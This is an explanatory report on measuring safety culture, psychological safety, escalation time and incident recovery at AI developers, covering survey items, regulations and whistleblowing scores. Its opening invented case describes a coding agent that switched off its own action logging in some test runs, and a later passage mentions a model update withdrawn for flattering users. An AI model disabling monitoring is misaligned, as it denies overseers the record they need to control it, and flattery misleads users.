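# Measuring safety culture and resilience in AI companies: psychological safety, time-to-escalation and incident recovery

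## What safety culture and resilience mean, and what can be measured

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. Resilience is an organisation's ability to notice trouble, respond to it, recover from it and learn from it. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals have tried for decades to assess both, and companies that develop AI are now expected to do the same. They can measure whether staff feel able to speak up, how long a warning takes to reach someone with authority to act, and how the company recovers after something goes wrong.

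In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company is reading test logs on Monday at 10:00. They are for a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, which is due for release on Thursday. In four of a thousand runs, the agent switched off the program that records its actions, and the company's release rule allows no such runs. The engineer suspects a fault in the test. She also remembers how coldly people treated a colleague who delayed the last launch. On Tuesday at 16:00 she tells the release manager, who has the authority to stop the launch and does so. Her team finds the cause, retrains the model and repeats the test, which the agent passes at 16:00 the following Monday.

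Her hesitation reflects a lack of psychological safety, which is a team's shared belief that members won't be punished for speaking up, asking for help or admitting a mistake. A survey might have detected her team's reluctance to speak up weeks before she opened the log. The time-to-escalation is 30 hours, counted from when she first saw the result, and would be longer if counted from the end of the test. The recovery time is six days if counted from the stopped launch to the passed test. A recovery rate is the share of incidents in which the company restores an acceptable state, defined in advance, within a stated time, so calculating one requires many cases. None of these figures shows whether the release rule was strict enough or whether the test would have caught a subtler fault.

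### Safety culture and safety climate

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term safety culture in 1986 in a report on the Chernobyl accident. According to *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units*, the agency blamed a poor safety culture both at the plant and in Soviet society more widely. The events before the accident help explain why the term was so broad. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the lessons of past disasters to AI, describes how a planned safety test was delayed for many hours, into the night, so that the reactor could keep supplying factories that had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The late shift did not recognise the hazardous condition that resulted, and the operators later insisted that they had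 followed procedure.

The 1986 report left the meaning of "safety culture" open and gave little guidance on how to assess it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) then defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues, as an overriding priority, the attention they deserve. Managers shape this culture through policy, resources and lines of responsibility, and staff at all levels shape it through how they respond. The advisory group expected every organisation to object that it already did all this, so it added a long list of questions for self-examination and argued that attitudes, though intangible, lead to tangible signs that can serve as indicators.

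All measurement in this field depends on that argument, which can fail at the step from signs to attitudes. A company can hold the training, fill in the forms and still treat the launch date as non-negotiable. Kroll and colleagues warn against thinking of culture as an operating system that management can install. They think documents and procedures help only where people use them to work through decisions.

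Safety climate is what staff say about safety at a given time, usually in answer to a survey. The idea is older than safety culture. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced it in 1980, in a study of Israeli manufacturing, as a summary of the perceptions employees share about their work environment. Later definitions, such as one quoted in *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, stress "a particular moment in time". Scholars still disagree about how the two concepts are related. *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* (Li, Goerlandt and colleagues, 2022) reports that some treat climate as one component of culture, while others think that culture creates the conditions in which a climate appears. Its analysis of 1,135 papers suggests that climate research concentrates more on questionnaires, and culture research more on the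 wider organisation and its management.

The difference between climate and culture matters when interpreting survey results. If an AI company surveys its staff in the week after a respected head of safety resigns, the score may drop sharply even though nobody has yet changed how they test or release a model. The drop reflects a change in climate, which may or may not lead to a change in culture.

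### Psychological safety

The standard account of psychological safety in teams comes from Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she defined it as a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking" and studied 51 work teams in a manufacturing company, partly by survey. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, which in turn linked psychological safety to team performance. A team's confidence in its own ability was not associated with learning behaviour once she controlled for psychological safety.

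Psychological safety is easy to confuse with a pleasant atmosphere. Boston University's *Psychological Safety* quotes Edmondson distinguishing it from group cohesiveness, which can make people less willing to disagree, and from permissiveness or constant good cheer. A close-knit research group may be happy and still score badly if nobody questions the lead scientist's evaluation results.

Her study covers learning and performance in one manufacturer. It does not show that a higher score prevents accidents, in factories or in AI companies. People can also speak up without being heeded. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Challenger space shuttle, where a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from controlling the decision. They argue that what matters is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand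 to treat such a concern as decisive, so that nobody has to argue for it each time. In the invented case, the written release rule was such an agreement. Without it, the engineer would have had to persuade her manager, two days before a launch, that four runs in a thousand were too many.

### Resilience and its four abilities

Resilience engineering is a school of safety research that studies how organisations keep working under changing conditions, as well as how they fail. Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, one of its central texts, defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that required operations continue, whether or not anyone expected the disturbance. He breaks it into four abilities:

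- **Respond.** The organisation detects that something has happened, recognises that it matters, knows what to do and has the resources to do it in time.
- **Monitor.** It watches its own performance and its surroundings for changes that could soon affect its work.
- **Learn.** It draws the right lessons from experience, and its behaviour changes as a result.
- **Anticipate.** It considers developments beyond current operations, such as new technology, new laws or changes in what customers want.

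Hollnagel sees resilience as something an organisation does, so no single number can represent it. He proposes a profile that rates each ability on a scale from "excellent" to "missing". The right balance of abilities varies by organisation. For example, a fire brigade needs to respond more than it needs to anticipate. Learning, one of the abilities, includes studying what went well. *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience* (Herrera, 2018) points out that the abilities also depend on one another.

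Hollnagel also claims that a resilient organisation is a safe one, because when more things go right, fewer go wrong. A higher success rate does mean a lower failure rate, but not necessarily fewer failures. If an AI developer's customers run ten times as many agents as last year, the number of failures can rise even as the success rate improves.

### Incidents, near misses and indicators

An incident is an event that caused harm or breached a safety limit the organisation had set, such as a deployed agent deleting a customer's files. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or ended by luck. If the agent issues the same delete command and it fails because a password expired the night before, that is a near miss. The stopped launch in the invented case is also a near miss. Releasing the model on Thursday would have been an incident even if no customer ever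 noticed, because it would have breached the release rule.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harm events and near misses as incidents, and calls the dangerous conditions that precede them hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions and found that the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, mainly covers harm that has occurred. A company's incident count for the same quarter could therefore vary widely depending on the definition it uses.

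Older industries value near misses because they happen more often than disasters and do less damage. Banking rules treat them as information for risk management, and international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of them, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues report that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

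Leading indicators are meant to warn of harm before it happens, while lagging indicators count harm that has already happened. The Energy Institute's *Performance indicators* (2011) applies the distinction to an organisation's risk controls. Leading indicators give some measure of whether the controls are adequate before there is a problem, and lagging indicators show how the controls performed once a problem occurred. For an AI developer, the share of planned security tests that staff completed before each release is a leading indicator, and the number of customers who lost data because of a faulty agent last quarter is a lagging one. Near misses and time-to-escalation can be classed as either, since they record a failure that has already happened and warn of a worse one.

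Whether an indicator leads or lags is separate from which danger it tracks. Hopkins (2009) makes this point about the Baker report on the oil company BP. One of the report's main findings was that companies should not use indicators of personal safety, such as injury rates, to measure process safety, which is the control of hazards like explosions and major leaks. The report also advised against relying mainly on lagging indicators. Hopkins argues that it sometimes conflates the two points. An AI company can make a similar mistake if it treats a fall in offensive chatbot replies as evidence that outsiders cannot steal its model.

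Labelling an indicator "leading" does not make it one. Hollnagel observes that organisations without a good understanding of how they function often pick "leading" indicators by association or spurious correlation. Any candidate indicator can be tested for reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results when the thing measured has not changed. If one reviewer starts the escalation clock when an automated monitor raises a flag and another starts it when an engineer reads the flag, they will get different times from the same logs, so the measure is unreliable. A measure is valid if it captures what it is said to capture. If a developer's average time-to-escalation falls from three days to three hours because staff have stopped reporting doubtful cases and pass on only the obvious ones, every reviewer may agree on the three-hour figure, but it is not a valid sign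 that staff are passing on warnings effectively.

Maturity models need these tests as much as single metrics do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a model with levels of safety culture ranging from "pathological", marked by blame and denial, up to "generative", and urges auditors to ask whether an AI company actively looks for its own hidden weaknesses. That is a good question, but assigning a company to a level does not yet measure its culture. Li and colleagues cite a review which found that users of such models typically paid little attention to reliability and validity.

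### Why accident counts reveal little

Severe accidents are rare, so a low count is weak evidence of safety. If accidents are independent and one developer's practices lead to a severe accident once in ten years on average, while a rival's lead to one every two years, the chance of a year without any is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, for the first company and e^(−0.5), or about 61%, for the second. One accident-free year therefore hardly distinguishes them. Five such years would be more informative, with a probability of 61% for the first company and 8% for the second, but by then both will have replaced their models several times and the record will cover systems no longer in use.

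Long periods without severe failures can also weaken safety. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that repeated satisfactory use makes people's reliance on an AI system grow faster than its merits justify, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this. They offer this as a hypothesis, without measurements. It fits Hollnagel's remark that rare events are hard to learn from because learning requires frequent and fairly similar occasions.

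Much of the harm also happens where the developer cannot see it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, lists news reports of agents wiping companies' codebases and chatbots giving people harmful advice. A cloud provider, a partner or a firm that built its product on the model may see the first signs, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see them all. Automated monitors miss many incidents even inside a provider's own service. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

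Having more reporting channels helps capture more events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation reporting captured 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, with most reports coming from one central system and the rest from at least ten others. But a count of voluntary reports still depends on both how many events occur and how willing people are to report them. NASA states that reports to its voluntary aviation system cannot establish total frequency or a stable trend, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes. If reports at an AI company double, its systems may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more willing to report problems.

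Some losses are permanent, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and suitable software and computers can run the model. The company can fix the vulnerability and change its passwords, but it cannot take back the copy. Recovery time for such a theft therefore measures only how long the company took to repair its defences. An incident count may miss the theft altogether. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, lists theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the wording quoted by Sidhu and colleagues.

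### What the three measures leave out

The three measures cover one of Hollnagel's four abilities, the ability to respond, better than the others. Time-to-escalation and recovery time both describe how quickly a company acts once someone has recognised a problem. They only partly cover the ability to monitor, because timing doesn't start until someone notices the problem. A company with poor monitoring can therefore have excellent escalation times for the few problems it notices.

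These measures capture little about whether a company learns. Psychological safety makes it easier to talk about mistakes, and Edmondson's teams did learn more where they had it, but the survey score measures what people believe, not whether they have changed how they work. By Hollnagel's test, if behaviour has not changed, then probably nobody has learned anything. Imagine that the agent in the invented case switches off its logging again in each of the next three releases, and the team repairs it in six days, then five, then four. The recovery figures improve while the company keeps making the same mistake. To catch this, someone has to record the cause of each incident and check whether it recurs.

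These measures do not cover anticipation. A survey records what staff believe now, and time-to-escalation and recovery time can be measured only once an event has occurred. None of them shows whether anyone at the company has considered what next year's model will be able to do, or what would happen if a rival's release halved the time for testing. Hollnagel thought that very few organisations put serious effort into anticipation. He would ask how far ahead the organisation looks and what picture of the future it works from, and answering those questions takes judgement more than counting. Some anticipation work leaves evidence that an assessor can inspect. Kroll and colleagues recommend premortems, in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists the reasons, and rehearsals in which operators break parts of a live system on purpose to practise recovery. An assessor can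 count such exercises, but what the company changed after them is more useful evidence.

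## What laws and outside assessors ask AI developers to measure

Lawmakers and outside assessors have proposed about a dozen indicators of safety culture and resilience for AI developers. Most are based on what a company has written down or told an assessor. The rest, such as whether managers act on a warning, depend on internal records that companies seldom publish.

Most of the proposals come from a few texts. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists signs of a healthy risk culture. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 require an internal channel for anonymous reports. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, grades nine AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling,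 Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for SaferAI, another nonprofit, scores twelve companies' safety frameworks. In these documents, developers explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks.

The table sorts the indicators by what they record. Where a text names no data source or collector, the entry gives the likeliest one.

| Indicator | Proposed by | Definition | Data source | Who collects it | Promise or behaviour |
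|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in raising concerns | European Commission | Staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Anonymous survey | Company | Neither: staff perceptions |
| Use of reporting channels | European Commission | Staff use the channels and the company acts on reports | Case records | Company | Behaviour |
| Non-retaliation | European Commission | The company punishes nobody for informing the authorities | Personnel and court records | Company, courts | Behaviour |
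| Monthly update | SB 53, SB 315 | The reporter learns the state of the investigation and any action taken | Case records | Company | Behaviour |
| Quarterly report to leadership | SB 53 | Officers and directors see reports and responses | Board papers | Company | Behaviour |
| Whistleblowing policy quality | Future of Life Institute | 29 items, each scored from 0 to 10 | Policies, company answers | Institute | Promise |
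| Effectiveness metrics | Future of Life Institute | The company tracks outcomes, delays, appeals and retaliation | Company statistics | Company | Behaviour |
| Absence of fear | Future of Life Institute | At least 70% of staff say they can raise safety concerns without fear | Anonymous survey | Company | Neither: staff perceptions |
| Track record | Future of Life Institute | Known cases, gagging clauses, leaks and safety-related departures | Press, courts, company statements | Institute | Behaviour |
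| Emergency response | Future of Life Institute | Tested rollback, live drills, duty roster | Company answers | Institute | Behaviour, as the company describes it |
| Risk governance | Stelling and colleagues | The framework contains commitments on decisions, audit, culture and similar matters | Published frameworks | SaferAI | Promise |

### Signs of a healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3 of the EU code asks companies that sign it to promote a healthy risk culture among the people responsible for "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause. The European Commission's final text gives seven examples of indicators:

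- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Staff who assess and reduce risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge them without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
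- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

The survey item is close to a request for a measure of psychological safety, but it covers three separate things. An engineer may know where to send a report but be afraid to send it. If a company averages the three answers, an awareness campaign can raise the score without reducing that fear. The results are more useful if the company reports each answer separately.

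The code sets no wording, frequency or pass mark for the survey. It also joins the seven examples with "and/or", so a company could plausibly satisfy the measure without surveying anyone. By March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already moved away from numerical targets. It contained no key performance indicators and advised readers not to expect any in the final version.

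Companies can decline to sign the code and show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission would begin enforcing the underlying rules. Signatories must review at least once a year whether they are following their own frameworks. They must also keep records of how they assess and reduce systemic risk, and the EU's AI Office can request those records. The Office could therefore probably ask to see a culture survey, but Measure 8.3 does not require the company to publish it.

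A company without a safety framework can consult *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, which evaluates AI models. The template is based mainly on the code and partly on SB 53, and has a section on risk culture next to one on readiness for serious incidents. METR warns that the template is not state of the art and may not fully comply with the code or SB 53.

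### Channels for raising concerns

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the law's rules on advanced models, or that its work creates a catastrophic risk serious and concrete enough to endanger the public. The company must update the employee every month on the investigation and its response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those accused in a report.

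Illinois's later SB 315 includes the same anonymous channel and monthly updates, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its comparison of the laws. Both states also protect covered employees who take such concerns to the authorities. The institute lists no matching provision from New York's RAISE Act, another state law on advanced AI.

These duties create dated records that a company can use to check whether it sent its updates on time. The records are little help in judging the quality of an investigation. A company that writes "still under review" every month for half a year has kept the person who reported a danger informed, but may have done nothing about the danger.

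To send monthly updates to someone who reports anonymously, a company also needs a system that lets investigators reply without learning who the person is. The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies on this, giving Anthropic 10 out of 10, Mistral 2, and the other seven zero. OpenAI received zero, although it told the institute that its policy allows anonymous reporting with technical protections. That score may mean only that the institute found no description of how investigators reply.

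That item is one of 29 in the institute's analysis of whistleblowing policies. It drew most of them from an international standard (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some specific to AI. It scored each item from 0 to 10 using published policies, codes of conduct, safety frameworks and company answers. Where it found no information, it gave zero. The averages were:

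| Company | Overall | Channels and coverage | Protection from retaliation | Investigation | Quality checks | AI-specific items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
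| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the top four and the rest is large, but the order of the top three means little. The overall score appears to be the average of the five group scores, so each of the four AI-specific items counts twice as much as each of the eight items on channels. If all 29 items count equally, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI finish within 0.1 of one another. Google's printed average for the AI-specific group is also 9, even though all four items show a 10. With an average of 10 for that group, Google would come first.

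Five of the nine companies returned the institute's survey, but Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions, selecting an option for no changes since last year. The other three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, said that the staff who handle reports can open an investigation themselves, even into senior management, and can hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI committed to acknowledging a report within seven days and giving an update within 30. Meta is developing a procedure that would send every report about catastrophic risk to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk.

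Anthropic has added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate its safety framework. This could help a hesitant engineer like the one in the invented case. It could also reduce the number of formal reports, so anyone comparing yearly totals needs to know when the informal option was introduced.

### Evidence that the channels work

The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. To score well, a company would have to track more than the number of reports. It would also need to track their outcomes, how long investigations take, how often people appeal, the share of anonymous reports, cases of retaliation and the satisfaction of those who reported. The institute found no evidence that any company does this in anything the companies had published or told it. Missing information also scores zero, so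 some companies may collect these figures without disclosing them. Publication is feasible, since the institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that are open about their internal whistleblowing systems, which includes publishing annual statistics.

All nine companies also scored zero on monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation ends. Long monitoring matters because a manager who wants to punish someone can wait until the next performance review.

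The institute's notes on best practice contain its only numerical target for culture: at least 70% of staff should agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear" in at least one anonymised survey of psychological safety. The institute also says a company should have had no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. It does not explain why it chose 70%, and it mentions no such survey in its entries for the nine companies.

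A company-wide percentage can also hide fear among the people whose concerns matter most. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 40 test models before release. If all 40 are afraid to raise concerns and everyone else is comfortable, the company scores 96%. At exactly 70%, 300 employees do not agree with the statement, and the figure doesn't show where they work. The target is a reasonable starting point for questions, but nobody has shown that companies above it handle warnings better than those below it.

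The institute gathers evidence of behaviour from known whistleblowing cases, gagging clauses, leaks and safety-related departures. Its reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The clearest example is Meta, which enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. An arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta's policy had scored 10 for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation but zero on whether it states that such agreements cannot block safety reports, so the policy analysis had already shown a weakness in this area.

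Case lists are also hard to interpret. One of the Google cases in the index involves a sales employee whose whistleblowing claim a judge later dismissed. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the institute found no reported cases. Some of its reviewers saw nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. A company may have no public cases because people can speak freely or because nobody dares to speak.

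### Escalation and emergency response

A company can measure time-to-escalation only if it has decided who has the authority to act. Many safety frameworks do not specify this. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. The Future of Life Institute is similarly concerned that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that outsiders cannot tell which body within Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of its executives. An engineer at such a company might warn three managers within an hour without reaching anyone who can stop the launch.

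Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported the scores with quotations and reasoning, and suggested improvements. They checked whether a commitment was present but did not rate its quality. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%.

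The median for risk governance was 20%, but a company combining its peers' best practices would reach 75%. This was the widest such gap in the study's four areas, and one explanation the researchers offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit. Risk culture is one of six topics under governance, alongside decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency, so the 20% is not a score for culture or for how freely staff speak up.

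At least three of these frameworks have changed since the study appeared in December 2025. Anthropic has moved to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind to version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta to an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI and xAI have also updated theirs. Not all the updates are stricter, as Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The index also covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026.

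The institute asked whether companies had tested their ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours or quickly restrict its features in an emergency. It also asked about live drills in the past year, a response plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock roster, and 24-hour contacts in government. Z.ai claimed to have all of these measures in place, although it has no published safety framework and scored zero on whistleblowing. OpenAI said it can withdraw models globally and had done so in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. It also described escalation thresholds and on-call staff. Anthropic referred the institute to its published documents, and the published responses include no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta.

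None of these answers includes a measured recovery time or the result of a drill. OpenAI's example is the most informative because it concerns a real event that outsiders could observe. An assessor could begin to check the claim if they knew when OpenAI decided to withdraw the update and when the last user stopped receiving it.

### Whether documents reveal practice

The main objection to both assessments is that they rely heavily on documents and company answers. A company with good lawyers could score well even if its staff are afraid to speak up, and a small, candid team could score close to zero because it has written little down.

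Both groups accept much of this. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify company claims, must assume that official reports are truthful and may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure. To partly address these problems, it considers each company's record separately from its policies and lets expert reviewers decide how much weight to give each. This had some effect on the grades. Meta scored one point below Anthropic on policy but received a D+ for governance and accountability, while Anthropic received a B. Those grades also cover each company's legal structure, so whistleblowing alone does not explain the difference. The method works only where a dispute has become public.

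Stelling and colleagues also warn that documented commitments may not reflect practice. They defend studying the documents because laws now refer to them, and because companies can use detailed scores to see what their peers have managed, while outsiders can use them to notice when a commitment weakens. SB 53 strengthens that case, since a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A regulator might therefore enforce a written promise to escalate certain test results within a day, although the researchers note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The same rule may also encourage vague commitments, because it is easier to show that a company missed a stated deadline than that it failed to act "as appropriate".

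The scores are therefore better evidence of what a company can be held to than of how it behaves. The trade publication eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), similarly recommends the index for comparing suppliers' governance but not for judging how safely a model performs in use. A low score is a good reason to ask a company for its case records and survey results, but they are worth requesting even when the score is high, because a company can publish an excellent policy and still quietly punish people. Of the indicators proposed so far, an anonymous staff survey has the best chance of detecting such punishment before it leads to a leak or a lawsuit, if staff trust the survey enough to answer honestly.

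## Running a psychological safety survey

*Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces* (Santana, Monte and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of psychological safety in software teams and found that most used the definition and seven survey items that Edmondson wrote in 1999 for her study of work teams. The items are a sensible starting point for an AI company too, but none of them mentions safety in the sense of preventing harm. The company has to add questions about that, decide who will see the answers, and check that a team's members gave similar answers before giving the team a score.

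### The seven items

Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate").

| Item | What it asks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do mistakes count against people on this team? | Reversed |
| 2 | Can members bring up problems and difficult issues? | As answered |
| 3 | Do people sometimes reject others for being different? | Reversed |
| 4 | Is it safe to take a risk on this team? | As answered |
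| 5 | Is it hard to ask other members for help? | Reversed |
| 6 | Is the respondent confident that nobody would deliberately undermine their work? | As answered |
| 7 | Does the team value and use the respondent's particular skills? | As answered |

Agreement with items 1, 3 and 5 indicates low psychological safety, so the analyst subtracts those answers from 8 before averaging all seven. An engineer who answers 2 on item 1 therefore scores 6 on it. If the analyst forgets this step, the averages will be wrong but still look plausible. Someone who feels completely safe would score 4.4 instead of 7, and someone who feels completely unsafe would score 3.6 instead of 1. Item 6 should not be reversed, because agreement is the favourable answer even though the original wording begins with "No one" and looks negative.

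Edmondson developed the items at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She first observed eight team meetings and held 17 interviews, partly to find wording the staff would understand. She then surveyed all 496 members of 53 teams, from production crews to sales and product development. Replies came from 427 people (86%) in 51 teams. Two or three managers who received each team's work, but were not on the team, separately rated its learning and performance. Afterwards she observed and interviewed members of seven teams with especially high or low learning scores.

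Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in learning behaviour when team members rated their own learning, but only 35% when outside managers rated it. People who like their team may rate it highly on everything, so the lower figure is probably safer to quote.

Edmondson's seven-item scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82. Alpha measures how closely the answers to different items move together, up to a maximum of 1, and 0.82 is good for seven items. Edmondson surveyed each team only once, so her results do not show whether a team would get the same score a month later. She also cautioned that her data could not conclusively separate psychological safety from trust, and that a single survey in one company could not establish cause and effect.

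### Single questions and newer scales

An engineer might admit a bug to her teammates but still be afraid to tell a release manager to stop a launch. A question about raising safety concerns measures that fear more directly. England's National Health Service (NHS) asks its staff every year whether they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice. The question takes seconds to answer, and the resulting percentage is easy to understand. But if people misread a single question, the analyst has no other answers to check it against.

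Small changes to the question also change the result substantially. *Speaking up in healthcare* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) reports that in 2024, 71.5% of NHS staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, 61.8% felt safe raising concerns about anything at all, and 56.8% believed their organisation would act on patient safety concerns. A company could report whichever of the three made it look best as its speaking-up score.

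Some newer scales deal with AI at work, though not with the dangers of developing it. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm with 11 items adapted from Edmondson's framework. The items cover individual psychological safety, respect within the team and team learning, with alphas of 0.79, 0.85 and 0.87. Employees with higher scores were more likely to use AI tools, but among those who used them, the score did not predict how often they used them or how long they had been using them.

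For an AI developer, one drawback of that scale is that it counts learning behaviour as part of psychological safety. Edmondson measured the two separately so that she could test whether they were related. Another drawback is that Reich and colleagues analysed the answers person by person and compared regions, job levels and years of experience, so their results don't show differences between teams. Their paper also shows why the response scale needs to be documented consistently. It describes a seven-point scale in the methods but reports averages on a five-point one. The overall average of 3.91 would be fairly positive out of five but slightly below the middle out of seven.

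The closest match by name is the "Open AI Voice and Dissent" subscale in *Measuring AI Leadership* (Akben and Coyne, 2026), which has 36 three-item subscales on how leaders behave in workplaces that use AI. It concerns whether leaders make it safe for team members to question an AI system's output. In a sample of 202 people who lead others at work, the average score was 5.75 out of 7, and the subscale's alpha of 0.76 was the lowest of the 36.

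The leaders in that study rated themselves, so a manager who punishes dissent could still report a 7. Akben and Coyne also have not published the exact wording of the items, so it is hard for an outsider to judge what a score means. On its own, the subscale is poor evidence that staff feel safe, but it might help managers reflect on their own behaviour. If staff answered matching questions about the same manager, it might also show a gap between the manager's ratings and theirs.

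Keeping the 1999 items also makes it easier to compare results with other research. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) mapped 112 studies and reported that inconsistent definitions and measures make it hard to build up knowledge across them. An AI company can avoid adding to this inconsistency by using Edmondson's seven items unchanged, then asking a few questions about safety concerns and reporting each of those separately.

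### Whom to ask, and about what

Psychological safety can vary widely under one employer. In Edmondson's earlier hospital research, a nurse in one team said that people were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a drug error, while a nurse in another said, "You get put on trial!" At the furniture manufacturer, a publications team scored 3.9, although two others with the same design and resources scored 5.0 and 5.9. The team is therefore the right unit of measurement for the seven items. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Implementing safety culture surveys*, a guide for hospitals in the Australian state of New South Wales, also recommends measuring safety culture by team.

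In an AI company, one person may belong to a research group, a launch team and an incident rota at once, so the questionnaire should specify which team its questions refer to. For a department, the spread of team scores is more informative than a pooled average. Questions about whether senior leaders act on warnings belong at company level, since no single team can fix that.

The safety questions should describe a situation that staff can picture. "I feel comfortable speaking up" might bring to mind a complaint about office space. For the engineer in the invented case, three statements would work better:

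- "I know who can stop a launch if a safety test fails."
- "I could report a failed safety test two days before a launch without harming my career."
- "If I reported a failed safety test, someone with authority would examine it before the launch."

Each statement covers only one thing, unlike the survey item in the EU code. The company should try the wording on a few people in different jobs, then keep it the same from one survey to the next. NHS England's *2025 NHS Staff Survey National results briefing* (2026) lists four questions whose results can't be compared with those from some earlier years because the wording changed.

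Contractors should take part too. Some may attack a model to find its weaknesses or review its most harmful outputs, and those whose contracts are up for renewal have an obvious reason to keep quiet. The NHS runs a separate survey for "bank-only" workers, who cover shifts without a permanent post. Only 17% of them replied in 2025, according to NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey for bank only workers 2025 National Aggregate Report*, compared with 49% in the main survey. An AI company that just adds contractors to its mailing list may get a similar result. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *2025 NHS Staff Survey Guidance for Participating Organisations* (2025) reports that text messages improve the response, and it allows organisations to use personal contact details that bank-only workers have supplied for work purposes. If enough contractors reply, the company should show their results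 separately.

### Anonymity and control of the data

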